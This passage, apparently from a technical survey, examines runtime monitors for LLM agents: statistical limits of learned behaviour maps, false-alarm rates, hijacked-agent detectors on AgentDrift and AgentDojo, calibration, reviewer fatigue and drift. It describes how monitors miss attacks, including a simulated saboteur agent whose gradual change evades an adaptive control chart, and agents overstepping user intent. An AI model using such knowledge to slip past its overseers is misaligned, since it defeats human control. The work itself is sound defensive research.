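A standard statistical bound indicates how rough the estimates may be. To estimate a single probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs are enough. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 185 runs, the lowest figure in the table. With only 30 runs, the error could be about 0.25 at the same confidence, so if ProbGuard estimates a 70% chance of staying safe, the true chance could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. A harm that occurs in 1% of runs also has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the 30.

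The number of traces required can be much higher because small errors in the transition probabilities can add up to a large error in the final risk. Suppose a car remains in the same state with probability 0.9998 and moves to safety or to a collision with probability 0.0001 each. The risk of an eventual collision is 50%. If the estimated collision probability is 0.0001 too high, the calculated risk becomes 67%. In the driving chains, the car likewise stayed in its state more than 99.9% of the time. For smoothed chains like these, the guarantee would require an impractical number of traces. Wang and Sun therefore used unsmoothed frequencies for driving, which gives a weaker guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks.

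Another approach is to keep the uncertainty in the estimates and plan for the worst case. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn a range for each transition probability that very likely contains the true value. Their shield starts with a budget, the highest acceptable probability of a violation, and allows only choices that keep the worst-case risk within what remains of it. In their experiments, these shields kept agents safe, while a shield that relied on single estimates could break the safety requirement.

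In the stove example, suppose the probability of the hazard when the robot is away is between 0.20 and 0.40, instead of exactly 0.30. In the worst case, the risk in the kitchen rises from 9.1% to 11.8%. With a threshold of 0.9, a monitor that used the single estimate would wait until the robot left, while a worst-case monitor would raise the alarm as soon as the stove was on. More data would narrow the range and remove many of these early alarms, so the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can offer safety from the start and fewer restrictions as data accumulates.

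More traces cannot fix a bad abstraction. The guarantee compares the learned chain with a true chain that has the same states, and assumes that such a chain exists. Suppose the state "stove on, robot in the kitchen" covers two equally common situations. In one, the robot is watching a pot and the risk is 2%. In the other, someone has just called it to another room and the risk is 16%. The chain averages these to 9%. More traces would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong in both situations. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would give no warning when someone called the robot away, because the chain would put the probability of staying safe at 91% when it was really 84%. Wang and Sun name this kind of error as a threat to their results.

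### Halting, asking or re-prompting

When the alarm goes off, the monitor can stop the agent, refer the decision to a person, or re-prompt the agent with a warning about the risk and let it continue. Wang and Sun compared stopping with re-prompting for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. They used SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks that includes dangerous ones.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
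|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at a threshold of 0.9 almost eliminated unsafe runs, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten. Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe runs and completed tasks add up to 100%, which suggests that every run counted as one or the other. If so, halting at 0.9 stopped 94% of the unsafe runs and 82% of the good ones. Random halting would stop the same share of each, so the monitor distinguished only weakly between them at this threshold. It did somewhat better at 0.7, where it stopped 87% of the unsafe runs and 66% of the good ones.

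Re-prompting at the same threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%. A false alarm does less damage when the agent can read the warning and carry on. But one run in seven was still unsafe, which would be unacceptable if the harm were a house fire. It's also unclear how much the timing of the warnings helped. At this threshold the alarm goes off in most runs, so a general safety reminder in every prompt might have had a similar effect.

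The best threshold for halting depends on how bad a violation is compared with a needless halt. If a violation does harm *H*, a needless halt does harm *F*, and the probability of staying safe is *s*, then halting is worthwhile when (1 − *s*)*H* > *sF*, or when *s* is below *H*/(*H* + *F*). For a violation nine times as bad as a needless halt, the threshold is 0.9. A threshold of 0.3 would make sense only if a needless halt were more than twice as bad as a violation, which is not true of braking and a collision. In the driving tests, 0.3 was the only tested threshold without false alarms, which is another sign that the chains overestimated the risk in safe traffic.

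A person asked to review an alarm can check things that the map leaves out, such as which account is about to receive a refund. Human review suits agents that can wait, such as one about to send money, but not a car that is 0.77 seconds from breaking a rule. People also have limited time. In the stove example, raising an alarm whenever the robot left the kitchen would call someone in a quarter of the runs that used the stove, and almost two-thirds of those calls would be unnecessary. Wang and Sun list human review as an option, but their household results cover only halting and re-prompting.

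### A good prediction can still lead to a bad intervention

Telling an agent that it may be about to fail can make it fail. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Intervention Paradox* by training a small language model to predict whether an agent would complete its task. The problem they found arises after an alarm is raised, so it is also relevant to alarms from a behavior map. The predictor was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

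On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, every version of the intervention reduced the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. With GLM-4.7, the best version made no difference. Nearly all the damage came from interventions at the very beginning of runs that would have succeeded. Agents often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search, which caused more alarms and interventions.

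Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three quantities. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of these that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

so the intervention helps only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, an agent running on Qwen-3-8B had *r* ≈ 12% and *d* ≈ 56%, so at least 82% of its runs would have to fail before intervening was worthwhile. About 89% did fail, and intervening helped. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version with a statistically significant gain raised success by 2.8 percentage points. An agent that usually succeeds would need a much gentler intervention.

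Better prediction wouldn't solve this. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor, which intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would raise success by 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent do each task twice and always picking the better result would raise it by 7 to 11 points. But this isn't an option if the agent has already sent the money or started the fire on its first attempt.

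Their measure counts completed tasks, but a safety monitor can be worth having even if it reduces that number, for example when halting the agent ruins a task but prevents a fire. The results matter more for re-prompting, which relies on the agent to respond well to a warning. Wang and Sun's agent mostly did, but another model may not, as the MiniMax-M2.1 results show.

### Intervening changes what the map describes

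ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without interventions, so its forecasts describe what will happen if nobody intervenes. A warning adds text to the agent's context that wasn't there in any of those runs. The agent may still be in the same state on the map, but the probabilities of its next steps have probably changed, so the monitor can't use the old ones to tell whether the warning worked. Wang and Sun's risk figures are therefore more useful for deciding when to intervene than for predicting what will happen afterward.

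A larger problem arises if the operator later updates the map with runs from the monitored agent, because the map then records the combined behavior of the agent and the monitor as if it were the agent's alone. Suppose the stove monitor warns the robot whenever it leaves the kitchen, because its probability of staying safe then falls below a threshold of 0.9. The warnings bring the robot back 95% of the time, and the other 5% of its absences lead directly to the hazard. A chain learned from these runs puts the risk for an absent robot at 6.6%, so the probability of staying safe is 93.4%. That is above the threshold, so the monitor stops warning, and the robot may go back to its earlier behavior.

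ProbGuard avoids this because it collects its traces before deployment and doesn't update the chain while monitoring. An operator who wants to update the map can record each warning as a separate step, so that "away, warned" and "away, not warned" are different states. This keeps the old estimate for an unwarned robot but provides no new data about that state, since the monitor now always warns. Halting loses even more information because it leaves no record of how the run would have ended, so a correct alarm looks the same as a false one. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without intervention. For dangerous tasks, the runs without intervention would have to be done in a simulator.

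## How many of the alarms would be false?

Every alarm costs something, whether it halts the agent, re-prompts it or takes up a reviewer's time. An operator therefore needs to know what share of the alarms will be true. That share is the monitor's precision, which follows from three quantities:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the prevalence of harmful runs, *R* is the monitor's recall and *F* is its false positive rate. The product π*R* is the share of all runs that are harmful and flagged, and (1 − π)*F* is the share that are harmless and flagged.

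Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day and 10 of these runs do harm, a prevalence of 0.1%. A monitor with a recall of 80% catches 8 of them. For at least half the alarms to be true, the monitor can raise at most 8 false alarms among the 9,990 harmless runs, a false positive rate of about 0.08%. The table shows what happens at higher false positive rates if recall stays at 80%.

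| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.89%, Skynet's rate on benign test runs | 8 | 89 | 8% |
| 3%, roughly TraceAegis's best rate on the hospital agent | 8 | 300 | 3% |
| 10% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

Better recall hardly helps. A monitor with Skynet's false positive rate would have a precision of only 10% even if it caught all 10 harmful runs. The ratio of true alarms to false ones is π/(1 − π) × *R*/*F*, where π is the share of runs that are harmful, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate. The monitor affects only *R*/*F*. If one run in a thousand is harmful, *R*/*F* has to be about 1,000 before true alarms are as common as false ones. Recall can't exceed 1, so the false positive rate has to be about 0.1% or lower.

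The problem arises only when the event being detected is rare. Failures are often common enough to avoid it, as in the SWE-agent runs. Serious harm is presumably much rarer, although nobody knows how often most agents cause it.

### Many steps, many chances to be wrong

These rates are for whole runs, but a monitor that works during a run usually checks every step. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless run of 200 steps at least once is

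1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

With 10,000 such runs a day, the monitor would raise about 1,800 false alarms. To flag only 0.08% of the runs, it could wrongly flag at most about four in every million harmless steps.

Errors on real runs probably aren't independent. A customer with an odd request may lead the agent through several unfamiliar steps, so false alarms cluster in a few runs and fewer runs have any. For a given error rate per step, 18% is therefore likely to be too high, and the true share of runs with a false alarm can't be above 20% however the errors are distributed. The figure still shows why a rate per step and a rate per run aren't comparable, and why a threshold on the highest surprise in a run flags long runs more often than short ones.

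### The argument in network security

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) brought the base-rate argument into this field. Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

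He then imagines a small site with a few dozen Unix machines that write a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if a detector flags every one of those records, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it flags only 70% of them, the same false positive rate makes 58% of its alarms true.

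The site has one security officer, who also has other duties. Suppose the officer could look into 100 false alarms a day. If the records are grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, that would permit a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. But at most two more alarms would be true, so precision would be about 2%, and by then, Axelsson writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The officer would stop trusting the alarms well before running out of time to check them. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would stop believing an alarm that was false half the time.

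The two statistical anomaly detectors that Axelsson compared with his target had false positive rates at least ten times too high. A hidden Markov model of system calls, which followed the approach that Forrest and colleagues began, did better than most and came close to the target. Its developers had tested it on nine Unix programs, mostly with data from production machines. Axelsson doubted that one method of selecting data would generalize, and he admitted that his own frequencies were assumptions.

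Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few sites used anomaly detection despite so much published research on it. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), they argue that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal behavior and has to treat everything else as abnormal, which works only if the training data cover all normal behavior. They call this a closed-world assumption, and real networks don't satisfy it.

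Sommer and Paxson also point out that a shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, while each false alarm about an intrusion takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be very expensive. Network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong. Detectors flag unusual activity, but the analyst has to work out what it means. Researchers also rarely have realistic data to test on, because real traffic is private and simulated traffic is too regular.

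A reviewer can understand a flag from a behavior map more easily than an odd distribution of packet sizes, because the flag comes with a named transition, such as look-up to refund. The other difficulties of detecting anomalies in network traffic also apply to agents, and the lack of realistic test data may be worse.

### What the published tests leave out

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, including those of TraceAegis, Skynet, Trajectory Guard and Zavrak's classifiers. In the test sets that included both normal traces and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the traces. No evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and six included no test on data from a second benchmark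 or source. The audit wasn't a systematic review and may have missed relevant detectors, but it covers much of the work so far.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors themselves, mainly on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. It has 5,536 traces of hijacked agents, 4,000 ordinary harmless traces, 1,500 harmless traces designed to be hard to tell from attacks, and 1,500 failed attacks. The test pool for the results below had 831 hijacked traces, 600 ordinary harmless ones and 225 hard-to-distinguish harmless ones.

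They compared five main kinds of detector:

- a behavioral classifier, which uses ten features such as the number of calls, the variety of tools and the length of the tools' outputs;
- a combined classifier, which also counts the calls to each tool;
- a sequence model, a small neural network that reads the tools in order and also receives the ten features;
- a text classifier, which uses the frequencies of words in the whole trace;
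- AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta that shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set.

None of these is a map learned only from normal runs. The sequence model is the closest, but it also learned from labeled attacks, which gives it an advantage. For the four trained detectors, Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and didn't adjust it afterward. They ran AlignmentCheck on two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, using its own rule, which flags a trace if any step is flagged. They calculated precision for a prevalence of 2%.

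| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence | Alarms per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |

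The combined classifier raises about twelve false alarms for every true one, despite an AUROC of 0.879. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.004, meaning one alarm in 250 would be true.

Precision also depends on which harmless runs the test contains. The combined classifier flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the hard ones. At 2% prevalence, its precision is 0.117 if every harmless run is ordinary, 0.076 with the test's mix, and 0.039 if every one is hard. The mix alone can therefore change the number of false alarms per true one from about 8 to about 25. With the same monitor, a shop whose customers mostly make simple requests could get far fewer false alarms per true one than a shop with many disputes.

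The text classifier's near-perfect result is mostly due to how AgentDrift was made. Each category of trace has its own template, and the classifier learned the templates' wording. For example, the token "2026" has nothing to do with hijacking, but it appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training traces and in under 5% of hijacked ones.

### Tools the monitor has never seen

Operators regularly give agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measure how familiar a set of runs is by its tool coverage, the share of tool calls that go to tools seen in training. They lowered coverage on the AgentDrift test by hiding the names of some of the 103 tools, and changed nothing else about the runs.

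| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positive rate, all known | False positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Sequence, trained with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5% to 7% | 5% to 7% |

Of the first three detectors, the sequence model is the best and the behavioral classifier the worst when every tool is known, and the order reverses when none is. The rankings cross near 50% coverage, where the combined classifier is no better than the behavioral one. An operator who chose the best detector for familiar tools could therefore end up with the worst of the three after replacing half the tools.

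The cause is that no training trace contained an unknown tool. The sequence model represents each tool as a list of numbers that it adjusts during training, with one extra list for "unknown tool". It never learned suitable numbers for that extra list, and the ones it had pushed harmless runs strongly toward the attack side. In the combined classifier, a run with only unknown tools has a count of zero for every known tool. Few training runs looked like that, and the classifier's weights multiplied the odds of an attack for such runs by a constant factor of about five to seven.

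Dropout prevents most of this. During training, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool with the unknown token 20% of the time, so the model had to learn to work without the tool's name. This did not hurt performance on familiar tools, and it kept the false positive rate almost flat. The model still ranked runs less well as tools became unfamiliar, because it had less information.

A directly-follows graph has the same weakness. If the shop adds a tool for store credit, the graph has no node for it, so every call to it is an unknown transition and causes an alarm. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test such graphs, but a builder could copy the idea by adding an "unknown tool" node and relabeling random training steps to estimate its transitions. Grouping tools by kind, such as those that only read and those that spend money, would give a new tool a suitable node as soon as it is added.

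Unfamiliar tasks hurt detection much less than unfamiliar tools did. No detector's AUROC changed detectably on tasks held out of training, whereas Zavrak's metadata classifier had done much worse on new tasks. All tasks within an AgentDrift domain share the same tools, which probably explains the difference. The reversal may also be less severe on other benchmarks. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one group of tools at a time in a second benchmark of recorded agent runs, the combined classifier didn't consistently do worse than the behavioral one.

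### A new benchmark

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. It supplied 2,294 traces with a successful attack and 392 with no attack, produced by five language models. Only 7 of its 67 tools occur in AgentDrift.

Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance on the AgentDojo traces, with an AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520. The text classifier, which had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, reached 0.520 and flagged nothing at its original threshold. The same types of detector reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo traces weren't unusually hard. But some of that success was also superficial. Five fixed phrases from the attacks appear in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the harmless ones, so searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998.

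AlignmentCheck, which Abbasi and colleagues hadn't trained on either benchmark, reached 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It checks whether an action serves the user's request, and that test stays the same when the tools change. But Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may somewhat overstate its performance.

Even this ranking didn't produce usable alarms with Llama. Its rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked traces and 17.3% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 at 2% prevalence. Claude flagged 88.3% of hijacked traces and 3.8% of harmless ones, for a precision of 0.320, but the uncertainty range is wide (0.203 to 0.591) because there were few harmless traces. On AgentDrift, the same monitor with Claude had a precision of 0.054.

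The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful attack, so the experiment can't show which difference made the trained detectors fail. Also, one language model produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo traces. Still, an operator who buys a detector trained on someone else's agents has no reason to expect it to work until they have tested it on their own.

### Setting the threshold on local runs

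Sometimes a detector still ranks runs well in a new setting but has the wrong threshold. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a neural network that reads embeddings of each step, so it can use the names of tools it hasn't seen before. When they held out a whole domain with all its tools, the network's AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959, but its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% in some domains, and its recall in banking fell to 34.5%. All the scores in a domain had shifted together, so the original threshold no longer fit. ProbGuard's false alarms in safe traffic may partly come from the same kind of mismatch.

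The operator can run the monitor silently on local traffic and choose the threshold from the scores of harmless runs. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the false positive rate has a guaranteed limit. The operator collects *n* harmless runs that the map hasn't learned from, scores them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a false positive rate of at most α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 10%, that is the 90th score. A new harmless run's score is equally likely to fall in any position among the others, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any scoring method and any map, although a bad map will have poor recall.

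The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With any particular set of 99 runs, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) calibrated a failure monitor this way with a nominal limit of 10%, and notes that the limit holds only in expectation. The monitor's average recall ranged from 56.1% to 93.0% across four benchmarks. A 10% rate may be acceptable for predicting failures, which are common, but is far too high for detecting harm with a prevalence of 0.1%.

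Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, correct for repeated checking. A threshold that is right for one step is too low for a run of many steps, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. They therefore take each calibration run's highest score and set the threshold from those maxima. The false positive rate then applies to the whole run, whatever its length.

The second problem is the luck of the calibration set. Sadhuka and colleagues choose a slightly stricter threshold so that the true rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ. This requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) harmless runs. For 95% confidence, the minimum numbers are:

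| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Harmless runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.08% | 3,744 |

With exactly the minimum number of harmless runs, 3,744, the threshold equals the highest score among them, so the monitor raises an alarm only when a run looks stranger than all of them. More runs allow a lower threshold and better recall. The table also shows roughly how many runs it takes to support a claim about false alarms. Skynet's benign test had 562 runs, far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.08% even if Skynet had flagged none of them.

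Sadhuka and colleagues also show how to make the score more sensitive. They divide the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failed run by the probability of seeing them in a successful one, as in the likelihood-ratio score that Cho and colleagues analyzed. If both probabilities were known exactly, the chance of this ratio ever reaching 1/α in a successful run would be at most α, and no calibration would be needed. For α = 0.08%, the ratio would have to reach 1,250 to raise an alarm. In practice, they estimate the ratio from labeled runs and still calibrate it. To use this method to detect harm, an operator would need examples of harmful runs, which are usually scarce.

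A map with only a few states may meet a limit on false alarms by raising no alarms at all. The stove map from the previous section can flag only 0%, 17.5% or 100% of harmless runs, so under a limit of 10% it would never raise an alarm.

### What calibration assumes

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration runs and the new run would be just as probable together in any order. In effect, the new run has to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes this assumption as often too strong for real agents, because documents, software interfaces and users' questions change.

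One partial solution is to give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble the current one. The effective number of runs is 1/Σ*w*ᵢ², where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. Suppose only 20 of the shop's 1,000 calibration runs involve the kind of dispute the agent is handling now. If those 20 share all the weight equally, the effective number is 20, which is too few to support a false positive rate much below 5%. *ToolChain-CRC* recommends reporting this number with each decision, so users know when a threshold is based on too few runs to be reliable.

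Unseen tools also break the guarantee. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applied thresholds to sets of tools that weren't in the calibration data. A single fixed threshold stayed within its risk limit in 14 of 24 conditions. Using a separate threshold for each role a field can play in a tool call raised that to 19 of 24, but this is an experimental result with no guarantee. Recalibrating on the new tools restores the guarantee once there are enough runs with them.

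Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking either. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabeled runs from each new domain and reset the thresholds to give the same share of alarms as before. The combined classifier's false positive rate fell only to between 22% and 31%, and the sequence model's recall dropped to between 12% and 27%. Without labels, the operator also can't be sure that the calibration runs are harmless. Any harmful ones tend to have high scores, which raise the threshold.

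### Alarm budgets

An operator can limit the number of alarms instead of the false positive rate. If reviewers have time for 50 a day, the monitor flags the 50 highest-scoring runs. This keeps the workload manageable, but the number of alarms stays the same however many runs are harmful. With 10 harmful runs among 10,000, even a perfect monitor would have a precision of only 20%, because 40 of its 50 alarms would be false. If an attacker hijacked 500 runs in one day, at least 450 of them would get no review.

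A budget that allows for unusual days would let the number of alarms rise when scores rise, but many monitors keep moving the threshold to hold the alarm rate constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that a threshold adjusted this way also adapts to slow changes in behavior, including harmful ones, while the alarm rate stays on target.

### Borrowing from other agents

A new agent has no harmless runs to calibrate on, and its map has many gaps. Its operator can use data from similar agents by replacing add-one smoothing with counts from a shared pool. Suppose a second shop starts using the refund agent and has recorded 20 look-ups, none of them followed by another look-up or directly by a refund. Add-one smoothing with five options gives both transitions a probability of 1/25 and a surprise of 4.6 bits, so a harmless retry gets the same score as a skipped policy check.

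Suppose also that, across a hundred other shops, 2% of look-ups lead to another look-up and 0.01% lead directly to a refund. If the new shop counts this pool as 50 observations of its own, the estimates become:

- another look-up: (0 + 50 × 0.02) / (20 + 50) = 1.4%, a surprise of 6.1 bits;
- refund: (0 + 50 × 0.0001) / 70 = 0.007%, a surprise of 13.8 bits.

The monitor can now flag the skipped check and let the retry pass. As the new shop records more of its own runs, they gradually outweigh the pool.

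Pooling works only if the agents have the same tools and their builders use the same abstraction. Cho and colleagues' replays between language models suggest that such agents share most transitions even when their language models differ, but the failed transfer from AgentDrift to AgentDojo shows that little carries over when tools and tasks differ too. Pooling can also make a map too permissive. If some shops don't require a policy check, their runs will make skipping it look normal on the map used by shops that do. The shared counts help build the map, but each shop should still set its threshold from its own runs.

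### A cheap filter followed by a careful one

A second check on flagged steps can remove most false alarms, with moderate drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project, which the user can undo. All other actions go to a language model that gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If the answer is no, the model looks at the action again and reasons before deciding.

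| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the second column from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also removed about 11% of the correct ones. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, precision would rise from 1% to 17%.

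These rates are per action. At 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent, and a session with 200 has a 55% chance. Anthropic makes this tolerable by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to continue. The system calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

A behavior map could serve as the quick filter, since looking up a transition takes almost no computation compared with calling a language model. But the second stage checks only the steps that the first one flags. A refund to the wrong account looks normal on the map, so it would not get the careful check. Steps that can do serious damage, such as paying out money, should therefore go to the second stage whether or not they look unusual on the map.

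### What a review team could handle

In corporate security, the median organization gets roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest gets close to 1,000, according to *From Hype to ROI* (2026). Li, Shen and colleagues worked with the security center of a large internet company for *SherAgent* (2026) and found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on alerts can therefore handle about 18 to 36.

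Reviewing an agent's run may take a similar time, since the reviewer has to read the request, the steps and the results. For 10,000 runs a day at a prevalence of 0.1%, the staff needed would be roughly:

| Monitor | Alarms a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 0.08% false positives | 16 | 1 |
| 80% recall, Skynet's 0.89% | 97 | 3 to 6 |
| Abbasi and colleagues' sequence model | 456 | 13 to 26 |
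| Abbasi and colleagues' combined classifier | 1,926 | 54 to 107 |

A team of five could just about keep up with the alarms at a false positive rate of 0.9%. But eleven out of twelve alarms would be false, and Axelsson objected that people stop paying attention when so many are false.

There is now some evidence of this for agents. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked permission for its commands. In each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous one, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These testers were busy with another task, so dedicated reviewers would probably do better. The decline may also reflect ordinary tiredness, and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic classifier.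 But the result fits Axelsson's prediction and suggests the whole system's recall could be far below its monitor's.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) groups the ways security teams reduce the load into filtering, prioritizing, correlating related alerts and giving analysts better tools. Correlation suits agents well. If the order database goes down and 60 runs repeat their look-ups, a reviewer should get one alarm about the database instead of 60 about the agent. Automated investigation can also help. SherAgent traces an alert to its origin in under four minutes for less than $0.10, and it succeeded in more than 96% of 980 spot-checked cases. That figure measures how well it explains alerts, but not how safely it could dismiss false ones.

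Prioritizing means reviewing the alarms with the largest expected harm first, where expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A 5% chance of a wrongful $2,000 refund has an expected harm of $100, while a 50% chance of a wrongful $40 refund has an expected harm of $20, so the less likely case comes first. Anthropic had a model grade the severity of flagged sessions from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions in which users had approved the actions by hand, 6.3% contained unrequested harm at level 7 or above, so a reviewer who could pick those out would start with about one session in sixteen.

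Such a ranking needs realistic probabilities, which depend on a prevalence that the operator has to guess. It also needs the size of the possible loss, which the monitor would have to read from the tool call.

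## What if the agent's behavior changes gradually?

Drift is a gradual change in what the agent normally does. It can make the map wrong even though no single run looks strange. For example, a threshold set on runs from March is right for June only if the agent still works the same way.

### Where drift comes from

An agent's behavior can change because its language model changes. Providers update models without renaming them, as Kaplan notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), so an agent can change even if its operator changes nothing. Kaplan cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior had reversed. Operators also change models themselves, by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples) or by shortening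 their reasoning to save money.

The agent's memory is another source of gradual change. Many agents store notes on past tasks and retrieve them later, so notes from a hundred old disputes can influence how the refund agent handles the next one.

The agent's surroundings change too. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists new users, different kinds of requests, updated document collections and changes in tools. A tool that isn't on the map causes alarms immediately, but an existing tool can change slowly. If the order database times out a little more often each month, the agent will repeat more look-ups.

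### A fixed map or a learning map

An operator can keep the original map or update it with new runs. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares these choices in simulations of five agents that answered questions from memory and learned by asking each other. The correct answers to 40 of the 50 questions never changed, while the other 10 changed from time to time, as the weather or a stock price does. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon got only about 20% of those 10 right, no better than guessing, so the agents' behavior had to drift for them to stay useful.

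Helm and colleagues summarized the group's answers at each time step as a single number and tracked it with a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. The chart raises an alarm when the number is more than *k* standard deviations from its average over a reference period. With a fixed reference period, the number gradually drifted out of the permitted range and caused repeated false alarms. With an adaptive reference period of the most recent 200 steps, the range moved with the agents and most of the false alarms disappeared.

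They then made one agent a saboteur. From step 400, the probability that it gave a fixed phrase instead of a real answer rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 steps, the adaptive chart detected the change easily. When it took 800 steps, the permitted range shifted as the damage grew, and the chart raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy declined slowly and stayed low, whereas it partly recovered after the sudden attack.

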